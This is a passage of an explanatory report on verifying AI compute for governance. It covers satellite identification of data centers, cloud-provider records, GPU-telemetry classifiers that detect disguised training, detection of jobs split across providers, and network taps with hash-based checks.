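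Large AI data centers are easier to find than Scher and Thiergart's 2024 doubts might suggest. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. Analysts usually start from a news report, company announcement or permit, then search the area. Finding an unannounced site from images alone is much harder.

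Cooling equipment is the best guide to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, based on the number and size of its fans. Epoch AI then multiplies this figure by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other sources. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two large fans each, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit.

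About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of computing power draw should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The group got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin when it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

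Permits and utility documents help to correct such errors. Backup generators usually need an air quality permit, which gives their number and capacity, and the application may include blueprints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes using images and documents together at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation as 150 megawatts. Another substation looked similar in size on satellite images, so the analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, and a later utility statement gave the same figure. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

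Satellite images are also good evidence of when each stage of construction was finished. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. A government that had agreed not to build new data centers would struggle to hide a site this large during the year or more that construction takes.

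Once a building's roof is on, satellite images show very little of the network inside. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures of the floor taken during construction might indicate how many rows of racks the owner plans, but not which chips will go into them. Infrared images could help show whether a building is in use, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But heat from training looks the same as heat from inference, unless the two vary differently over time.

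A lack of backup power suggests that a site is used for training, but doesn't prove it. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, whereas customers notice an outage immediately. However, an operator that can redirect customers' requests to another site during an outage also has less need for generators. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generation for its GPUs, which Microsoft explains by the reliability of the local grid. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists serving customers around the world among the uses of Fairwater sites.

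### Whether anyone assigns the sites a purpose

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public database of these facilities, but it does not sort them into training and inference sites. Epoch AI's definition in *Data Centers* covers buildings that may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. The 96 listed sites have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The largest by that measure is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts.

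Epoch AI estimates a site's computing performance in the eight-bit number format that it believes most frontier training runs use, but this choice of unit doesn't indicate what the site is for. The group often cannot establish who uses a data center, or what share each customer has, because the rental agreements are secret. Most of what the public knows about the purpose of Abilene and Fairwater comes from OpenAI and Microsoft.

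The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 it covered about 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. The missing capacity includes many sites below 100 megawatts, which matter more if operators can combine them.

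### Clusters that span several sites

Epoch AI usually treats buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, and notes that these buildings "may or may not be networked together." Operators now also link sites much farther apart.

WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, has connected two data centers in Georgia 83 kilometers apart. WhiteFiber (2026) reported that the link carried 111.2 terabits per second in tests, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The link had become a commercial deployment by September, according to *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026), which was published by the company that supplied the network. The link could carry about 50 times the 2.2 terabits per second that, by the earlier estimate, two large pods would need to exchange while training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

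The largest companies build on a bigger scale. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft has connected them with a dedicated fiber network that supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to its cloud chief, quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links between regions of 16 to 48 petabits per second, 40 to 120 times as much.

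Building network capacity like Meta's leaves visible evidence outside the data center. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) puts the capacity of each pair of long-distance fibers at 51.2 terabits per second, so 16 to 48 petabits per second would take roughly 310 to 940 pairs. In most cases Meta has to dig to lay that much fiber. Beyond 150 kilometers it would also need large amplifier stations, which require their own planning permits. Nokia reports that 288 fiber pairs used to be common on new routes and that some now have as many as 3,456.

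Joining two sites into one AI cluster would also change purchases. Cisco estimates that two sites normally need 1,000 to 2,000 long-distance optical ports for ordinary company traffic, and that a joint AI cluster needs thousands more. A very large fiber connection between two sites may be the best evidence an outsider can observe that the owner wants to train across them, because serving units in different cities send each other little data. Meta says that one pair of sites in its AI network has twice the capacity of the global backbone it spent ten years building, which already connected data centers serving billions of people.

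Failing to find such a connection proves much less. WhiteFiber's 111 terabits per second would fit on three fiber pairs of the kind Meta uses, and WhiteFiber ran its test over dark fiber, which is cable already in place but unused. Microsoft also reused some fiber it had acquired years earlier. A state that wanted to hide a joint cluster could likewise use existing fiber, which would leave no new trench to show up in satellite images.

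Sites that are far apart can also train a model together. In a test that Nvidia describes, 3,072 GPUs, split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart, trained a model with 340 billion weights. They kept more than 96 percent of the efficiency of a single site. Training over much slower links is also possible but loses more efficiency.

### Site size and distance from users

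A site's size was a better clue to its use when training had to happen in one place and few companies needed large numbers of accelerators to serve customers. Today the average site in Epoch AI's database has capacity for about 157 megawatts of computing equipment. At Microsoft's rack density, and with Epoch AI's 14 percent allowance for other equipment, that is enough for about 70,000 Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI's production pretraining job used 50,000 GPUs. Most of the large sites that outsiders can find are therefore big enough for large training runs, and many also serve customers.

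Size can still rule out some possibilities. A site with 5 megawatts would hold only about 2,000 of these GPUs, too few to pretrain a frontier model in a reasonable time without help from other sites. The observer would then have to work out which sites those could be. A single building is too small a unit for this assessment, and often a campus is too. Meta has filled whole buildings with non-blocking clusters of 18,000 GPUs, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), and now joins such buildings into larger clusters.

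A site's distance from its users indicates almost nothing about whether it is used for training or inference. In Nvidia's test, a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice that delay, and it would matter even less to an agent working for an hour on a programming task. Operators can therefore put inference wherever they find land and electricity. Microsoft gives the same reasons for building its second Fairwater site so far from the first. A remote site with a large power supply is suitable for both training and inference.

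## What a cloud provider can tell from its own records

A company that rents out accelerators knows much more about them than an outsider with satellite images, because it built the network, assigned the chips to a customer and bills for the hours used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that regulators use such records to check what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computation it has used. They interviewed six cloud providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and concluded that most of the necessary data already existed.

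| Record | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

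Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a customer normally specifies the chips and the network in the order, so the provider knows both without looking at any code or data. Some customers rent bare metal, meaning servers on which they control all the software. It is harder for the provider to collect readings from inside those servers, but it still runs the network between them.

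### How much computation, and what kind

Billing records are enough for a rough estimate of computation. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time and an assumed utilization, the share of top speed that real work achieves. Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent. For 40,000 H100s rented for 90 days, that gives

40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 10²⁶ operations,

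the level above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run. (Heim and colleagues' own estimate for that level is higher, at around 60,000 chips.) The result is approximately a ceiling. The customer could not have carried out a much larger training run on those chips, but may have spent the whole amount on inference or on hundreds of small experiments.

To tell training from inference, the provider has to look at how its chips were used. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators, keep them busy at a fairly constant level, produce regular patterns of traffic between servers and exchange little data with the internet. They expected inference to be more variable.

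In 2024 the idea that a cloud provider could identify workloads from its own records was mostly a hypothesis. Earlier researchers had built classifiers, programs that sort workloads into categories, that were about 95 percent accurate. But they had mostly run the workloads themselves, with standardized software and few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would hold in a commercial data center, and warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant a report to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they were doing, checking the declarations with a classifier, and having people investigate the doubtful cases.

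### A classifier that uses nine readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tests the idea much more thoroughly. Its lead authors are Robi Rahman, of the institute that wrote the draft treaty, and Sabiha Tajdari, of the University of Virginia. They recorded nine counters about once a second, all of which Nvidia's GPUs provide without slowing down: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the rest of the server.

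The collection has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The largest model in the training runs had 70 billion weights, while the inference runs included DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion.

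Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variation and how regularly a signal repeated. They then trained a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a window shows AI training. They put all windows from the same run into either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing a run.

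It classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Cutting the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. The harder tests left a whole category out of the training data:

| What the classifier had no examples of | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An ordinary workload | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model | 99.4% or better |
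| A kind of disguised workload, across all 20 kinds | 92.2% on average |
| A kind of disguised workload that used several GPUs | 99.6% or better |
| The hardest disguised workloads | 43–87% |

Detection of a disguise rose to 100 percent once the training data included examples of it. A provider would therefore need to keep updating its classifier and could not rely on it to catch a new disguise the first time.

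The false-alarm rate may matter more in everyday use. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals and customers secretly use 20 of them for training. If the error rates for windows also applied to whole rentals, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but would also flag about 30 innocent customers, so most of its alarms would be false.

Pretraining occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks, so a provider could ignore brief alarms on a few chips and act only when most of a customer's GPUs have looked like training for days. This would remove random errors, but it wouldn't help with an inference service that always resembles training, because the same mistake would recur on every GPU. Rahman and Tajdari also note that the classifier's users can adjust its threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

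### Why training leaves a trace

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with P weights therefore needs about 2P operations per token, and inference stops there. In training, the backward pass follows, with two calculations for each layer. One finds the gradients for the layer's own weights, and the other finds the errors to pass back to the layer before it. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4P operations and the total is

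2P + 4P = 6P operations per token,

three times as many as inference. A developer can't leave out the backward pass, because without gradients the weights would not change. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue that evaders can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot make training as cheap as inference.

Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but the nine counters do not show how many tokens a GPU has processed. A GPU that serves three times as many tokens therefore does the same amount of arithmetic as one that trains. In a separate test on one GPU model, Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training with that in 286 set-ups that did no training. About 35 percent of those set-ups fell within the training range, including many that processed prompts for a language model. A provider could not rely on a simple threshold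 for how heavily the chips are used to identify training.

Changes in power and memory use over time are more informative than absolute levels. A training run repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, usually on batches of the same size. Each cycle took roughly six seconds when Meta trained Llama 3, so one reading per second would show the pattern. The load on a chatbot's servers instead depends on when people send requests and how long the answers are. In the version of their method that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use, the stage that separates training from inference uses only such patterns, not absolute levels of power and memory.

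### From eight GPUs to a data center

Each run used at most eight GPUs, all in one server. A frontier training run uses several thousand times as many, and its traffic crosses networks that this experiment did not include. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because they require so much communication. That is plausible given the size of the gradients, but nobody has shown it with these counters.

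The inference runs are a bigger concern for a provider because they did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is what most large inference sites run. Software for such services combines requests from many people to keep the GPUs busy, so the load may be steadier, and therefore more like training, than the inference in the experiment. The false-alarm rate on a real fleet could therefore be higher than 3.06 percent. Reinforcement learning would also be difficult to classify. In the Beam developer's campaign, roughly four-fifths of the GPUs were running the model and not updating it, so a classifier that judged each GPU separately might correctly label most of them as inference without identifying the campaign as training.

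The results on new hardware are more encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100 percent for eight of the nine and between 99.4 and 99.8 percent for the B200. Many of the test workloads had probably also run on the eight models used for training, which made the test easier. Variety in the training data was important, since classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data center GPUs. AMD's and Huawei's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips remain untested.

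### When the readings may be false

A cloud customer who controls only the software inside a rented virtual machine cannot change the GPU readings the provider collects. An operator that owns the machines can change its readings and could send false ones to an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this does not happen. They say that justifying this assumption would require hardware with a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures that prove where the data came from, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine.

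Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs lack these protections, so they tried to avoid relying on the GPU's own readings. Their method gives the GPU a task and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. Some tasks use the general-purpose cores and others use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

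Another of their tests checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs those data. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the operator had moved the data to the server's ordinary memory. When the same chip ran a model with 72 billion weights, its memory could not hold both the model and the random data, and this was detectable from the delay.

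These tests show whether a GPU is busy or its memory is occupied, but not whether it is training. The competing work in the experiments was mostly inference. The timed tasks use power and slow down legitimate work if they run continuously. The memory test barely slows anything, but it occupies 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of an H100's memory, which leaves little room for a customer's model. Monfared and colleagues did not measure rates of false alarms or missed detections. Their method could help confirm that an operator has left its chips idle. For a facility that has promised only to serve models, a sensor outside the chip looks more useful. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a power probe to separate training from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

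### Jobs split among several providers

A developer could divide a training run among several providers, one after another or at the same time, so that each provider has records only of a job too small to report. Egan and Heim describe a similar problem in banking, where some customers began to break up their payments when US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers would have to share with each other or with a regulator about every large job. The list includes the customer's identity (or a code that stands for it), the total number of operations, the rate of computation, the bandwidth between servers and the amount of data exchanged with other jobs. The regulator would add together a customer's successive jobs, and also simultaneous jobs that exchange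 more than a set amount of data. If the law requires reports above 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for single jobs. A developer would then have to split a reportable job into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the threshold.

The rate of computation is useful because it exposes a run divided into successive pieces. Seferis and Fist want to make secret training take at least three years or so, by which time the resulting model would be out of date. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years requires

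10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations per second,

which about 3,100 H100s could supply at 34 percent utilization. Any customer with more than that would therefore attract attention, including a company that only serves a popular model. Their proposed test for a single job uses its size, its rate and the bandwidth between its servers, and a large inference fleet can exceed all three limits. The shared records would produce a list of customers large enough to train. A classifier or an inspector would still have to find out which of them were training.

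Seferis and Fist accept the extra false alarms because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training, and few customers to operate at that scale. They argue from stated assumptions and did not run an experiment. Low-communication training weakens their argument because if a run can use smaller clusters in many places, many more providers have to take part.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by computers that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If two providers' clusters trained a model of 405 billion weights in this way and sent four bytes per weight, the traffic would average

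1.62 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2,280 s ≈ 5.7 Gb/s

in each direction. Providers already measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so they would have a record of it. But 3,000 GPUs that each produced 10,000 tokens per second, at 250 bytes per token, would send customers about 60 Gb/s. The total volume would not look unusual. Terabytes going to a single address at another provider would, which means that the providers would have to compare destinations and times as well as totals. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the separate parts of a run need to exchange almost no data.

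American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals. Egan and Heim find some hope in a statement by US authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This method works only if a customer appears under the same identity on both lists, so providers would need to identify the people who own shell companies.

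Companies now gather some of this information for other purposes. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, reports a Commerce Department rule against renting chips remotely to get around export controls. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, writes that data centers abroad now need a license to supply more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. To comply, they have to add up what each such customer uses. Faisal also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia asks smaller cloud companies for their customer lists and each customer's needs before it allocates GPUs. If that is right, Nvidia may be able to see one developer's orders across several competing clouds, though not what the developer does with the chips.

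### What the records reveal about customers

The nine counters contain no code, data or weights, so they are easier for customers to accept than a software inspection. But they can still reveal commercial secrets that a rival would want, such as when a developer began a large training run and how many chips it used, and some cloud providers compete with their own customers. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which other researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second are much less detailed, but a provider that measured more finely to catch disguised training would also learn more about honest customers' models.

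Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Contracts would have to state what data the provider collects and how it may use them. This might not reassure foreign customers. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

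Confidential computing could reduce the conflict. It hides a customer's code and data from the provider in protected areas of a chip, and could also let the customer prove a chosen fact about a job, such as how much computation it took. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these proofs in commercial use.

### When the provider is also the developer

A cloud provider's records are useful evidence partly because the customer did not write them. That advantage disappears when a company such as Google or Meta trains models in its own data centers. There may be no order or invoice, and the company would have to report its own violations. It also controls the servers, so an outsider would have to treat its GPU readings with the suspicion that Monfared and colleagues recommend.

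Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own chips could keep the same records as cloud providers. Somebody independent would have to check those records. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, a whistleblower scheme, licenses for providers and a register of chip sales. With a register, a regulator could compare the chips a company bought with the clusters it declared, and ask about any missing chips.

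They see a similar problem where a provider and a developer have close financial ties, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, or Amazon and Anthropic. Both companies gain when the developer makes rapid progress, so both have a reason to report falsely. This limits what cloud records could prove about Anthropic's delay. Amazon's bills would show little, because the accelerators stayed busy with other work. Its records of utilization and traffic could show whether a large cluster had begun pretraining in November or December. But an outsider would have to trust Amazon, and every other provider Anthropic uses, to hand over complete records, and would also need a classifier that works on Trainium.

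## Measuring the traffic between machines

Training moves far more data between servers than inference does, so an inspector might be able to tell them apart just by counting bytes. Network cards and switches already keep these counts, which contain no code, weights or customer messages. The inspector still has to choose the right cables to measure and make sure that the operator cannot falsify the count or send traffic by another route.

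### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this in 2026 on a cluster of only two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network card's byte counter every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

The training runs fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion. Each run split the model's weights among all four GPUs, so every step sent weights as well as gradients over the link. The inference runs generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan 2.2.

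| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB/s, without pause |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, then bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |

Training sent roughly 100,000 times as much data as text generation, and over 1,400 times as much as image generation at its peak. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. All the training traffic exceeded 1 MB/s, while inference traffic did so only when a model was loading.

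These limits would cause false alarms at some sites. The image model received only one request every two seconds, yet an hour at its peak rate would have produced 2.5 GB, enough to set off the hourly alarm. A real serving unit would also set it off, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 send 1.4 MB/s, or about 5 GB an hour, even at two bytes per token. They chose the limits from graphs of these same runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often false alarms would occur at other sites.

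An inspector could probably solve the problem of loading a model, because loading happens rarely and moves data only one way, whereas copies of a model in training both send and receive data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest loading weights from a server that the verifier trusts, which could first check whether the model is permitted.

The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo, and the two servers synchronized only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still set off the alarm. A developer could avoid bursts by spreading each exchange over a longer time, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. The hourly limit would then matter more. At four bytes per weight, one exchange for the 8-billion-weight model is 32 GB, or 16 hours' allowance. For a model with 671 billion weights, even at two bytes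 each, an exchange would take

1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (2 × 10⁹ bytes per hour) ≈ 670 hours,

about four weeks. Compression would shorten this. So would a higher limit, which a site with real customers would need.

The software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an average developer could easily fake its readings. It also monitored only the main network card, so it would have missed traffic over a management network. Production hardware with a better meter could fix both problems. The choice of inference workloads is a more basic limitation. Llama 2 70B fits into one of these servers, so the measurements included none of the heavy traffic that passes between servers when one copy of a model spans several machines.

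### Where the meter sits

DeepSeek's decode units, which spread the model's experts over 18 servers, show how much this matters. DeepSeek's technical report describes a model with 61 layers, of which 58 contain experts. In each of those 58 layers, a token goes to eight experts (besides one that every token uses) as a list of 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sends each number out in one byte and gets the result back in two. The traffic for one token is therefore at most

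8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes × 58 layers ≈ 10 MB.

nacicankaya, the name under which the researcher Naci Cankaya writes on Substack, quotes DeepSeek's figure of about 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode server. That gives

14,800 × 10 MB ≈ 148 GB/s

for each server. Eight links at 400 Gb/s can carry 400 GB/s in each direction, so the hardware could handle this.

The true figure is probably lower. Some of a token's experts may be on the server processing it, and when two experts share another server, both can use one copy of the data. With experts placed at random across 18 servers, this would cut the traffic by about a fifth. If a token's eight experts were always on just four other servers, the traffic would halve to 74 GB/s. Even then, a meter on one server's InfiniBand links would read about 25 times the highest rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded during training.

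At the edge of the serving unit, almost all of this disappears. Only requests and answers cross the boundary, provided that it also encloses the prefill servers and their KV caches. At 250 bytes per token, including the labels that come with streamed answers, each decode server accounts for

14,800 × 250 bytes ≈ 4 MB/s,

and 18 servers for about 67 MB/s. The same server, doing the same work, produces a reading up to 40,000 times higher on one set of cables than on the other.

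An inspector therefore has to know which servers make up a serving unit, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate the unit's size, because a larger boundary can hide more. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests that a few hundred accelerators are enough for an inference unit. In Cankaya's example, 256 GPUs in 32 servers handle both prefill and decode. They produce 385,000 tokens per second, or 96 MB/s at the boundary, and incoming text adds less than 2 MB/s. By the earlier estimate, a single copy of DeepSeek-R1 in training would exchange about 2,800 times as much.

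Images raise the figures, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model, similar to the overhead that labels add to streamed text. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that a 72-GPU rack receives 30 to 60 MB/s when requests contain many images, but this estimate comes from an AI research tool and was not measured on a working rack. Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic entering and leaving an AI data center as an open question. Backups, software updates and monitoring data could easily exceed customer traffic.

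### Recording what crossed the cable

Counting bytes cannot show whether a large transfer was a backup or a set of gradients, but a network tap can preserve evidence of the content. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep precise records of trading, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 tapping and recording devices in Frankfurt.

A passive tap splits the light in an optical fiber, sending perhaps 90 percent on to its destination and 10 percent to the inspector's equipment. It adds no delay and cannot change the message, but it weakens the signal. An active tap receives the message and sends it out again, which adds a short delay. Customers who already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token would not notice the delay, but it might slow down accelerators working together on one model. Copper cables cannot be split like this, so tapping them requires electronics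 that read and regenerate a very fast signal.

The operator would hardly agree to hand over a copy of everything. In the scheme that nacicankaya describes, the verifier receives only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The check then has four steps:

1. The operator declares what its machines are doing and stores the data that cross the tap.
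2. The tap computes hashes of those data and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers that both sides monitor.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, then repeat the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.

The verifier does not need to check much. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

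1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, however many records there are in total.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The operator can put its own splitter on the cable that leaves the tap, compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a design for a device at the edge of a data center. To keep an operator from hiding messages in the timing of packets or in the arbitrary numbers in their headers, the device sends packets out on a new schedule and replaces those numbers with random ones that both sides generate together, so that neither can choose them. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months for a demonstration version.

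Repeating the work is the step most likely to cause false accusations, because GPUs do not always reproduce a calculation exactly, and even a slight difference in the data produces a completely different hash. For traffic at the edge, the operator can avoid part of the problem by keeping the original data, which nacicankaya considers affordable. The sealed computers would still have to accept small differences when they repeat a calculation, and a cheater could hide information in those differences.

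Encryption is a smaller obstacle today because operators usually hold the keys and most accelerators do not encrypt the links between them. Nvidia's confidential computing may change that, since it keeps the keys inside the chip, where the operator cannot read them.

### Tap points and costs

The best place for a tap depends on what the inspector needs to see, and taps cost more the closer they are to the accelerators. The table gives nacicankaya's estimates of these costs as a share of the facility's total cost.

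| Tap point | What crosses it | Cost of the taps |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Requests, answers, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, models being loaded, saved copies of weights | 0.3–0.5%, or up to 0.75% in a more detailed estimate |
| Optical part of the backend network | Gradients, activations, KV caches | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Tensor-parallel and much expert-parallel traffic | No estimate; at least a year before production could start |

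Measuring traffic at the edge is cheap because so little crosses it. A site with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 256-GPU units, which each send customers 0.77 Gb/s of answers, or about 600 Gb/s in total. nacicankaya allows for 100 times as much in case other traffic is much heavier. About 150 programmable chips and 300 transceivers could handle that for $885,000. The site in the comparison, xAI's first Colossus data center, cost about $9.3 billion.

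All these estimates cover only the cost of parts. The guards, cameras and sealed enclosures that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap could easily cost more than the tap.

Recording all traffic is not feasible in the backend network, where one 256-GPU unit can exchange up to 205 terabits per second with other units. The proposal is to put a splitter on each of the unit's 256 fibers and use an optical switch to connect one at random to the recorder. This would record about 0.01 percent of the traffic. The equipment would cost around $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. Tapping deeper in the network would cost more, mainly because many short links use fiber that does not suit splitters, so the operator would have to replace the transceivers.

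A sample of 0.01 percent of the traffic should be enough to detect pretraining. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 in training sends 1.34 terabytes of gradients at every step, and 0.01 percent of that is 134 megabytes. Over a run of thousands of steps, gradients would appear in the sample many times. Recognizing them is harder, because a recorded gradient is just a list of numbers. The operator would have to label each transfer with its job, layer and data type, and the verifier would repeat part of the declared job to check the label. If an operator labeled gradients as activations from a chatbot, running the chatbot again would not produce the same numbers.

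Sampling in the backend also has practical drawbacks. By nacicankaya's estimate, even a splitter that takes 10 percent of the light would noticeably increase link failures, because some links in a large data center already have a weak signal. The optical switches are also scarce, with about 10,000 made in 2023. Nacicankaya estimates the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which would need almost 59,000 switches at one for every 256 GPUs. Taps at the edge could be deployed much sooner.

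### What prototypes have shown

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical taps from Ulyssean in 2025 and from the engineering company Amodo in 2026. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of whether ordinary hardware can compute hashes fast enough for one 400 Gb/s link.

A server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more when using either of the two fastest kinds of hash, but it fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. A network card with its own processor, which would take up much less space, reached only about 162 Gb/s. All the traffic came from a generator, not an AI workload.

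Small packets could be a problem at the edge of an inference site. If each streamed token travels in its own packet, a typical packet holds about 250 bytes, well within the range where Amodo's server fell behind. The edge has few cables, so several servers could share the load there, but using one server per link in the backend would be impractical. Amodo plans to try programmable chips, which are smaller and may be faster. nacicankaya already assumes such chips in the cost estimates.

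The hashes also take a lot of storage. Amodo calculates that each hash needs at least 128 bits, because with 64 bits two different packets would too often share a hash by chance. A full 400 Gb/s link carries about 32 million packets of 1,500 bytes a second, so storing one hash per packet would take roughly 45 terabytes a day. Cankaya's design reduces this by computing one hash for each group of packets.

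Much less effort has gone into proving that an inspector has installed the taps correctly and that no cable bypasses them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's review of the field rates this problem "not on track", along with physical security and the security of the computers that would repeat the work.

### Training that stays inside the boundary

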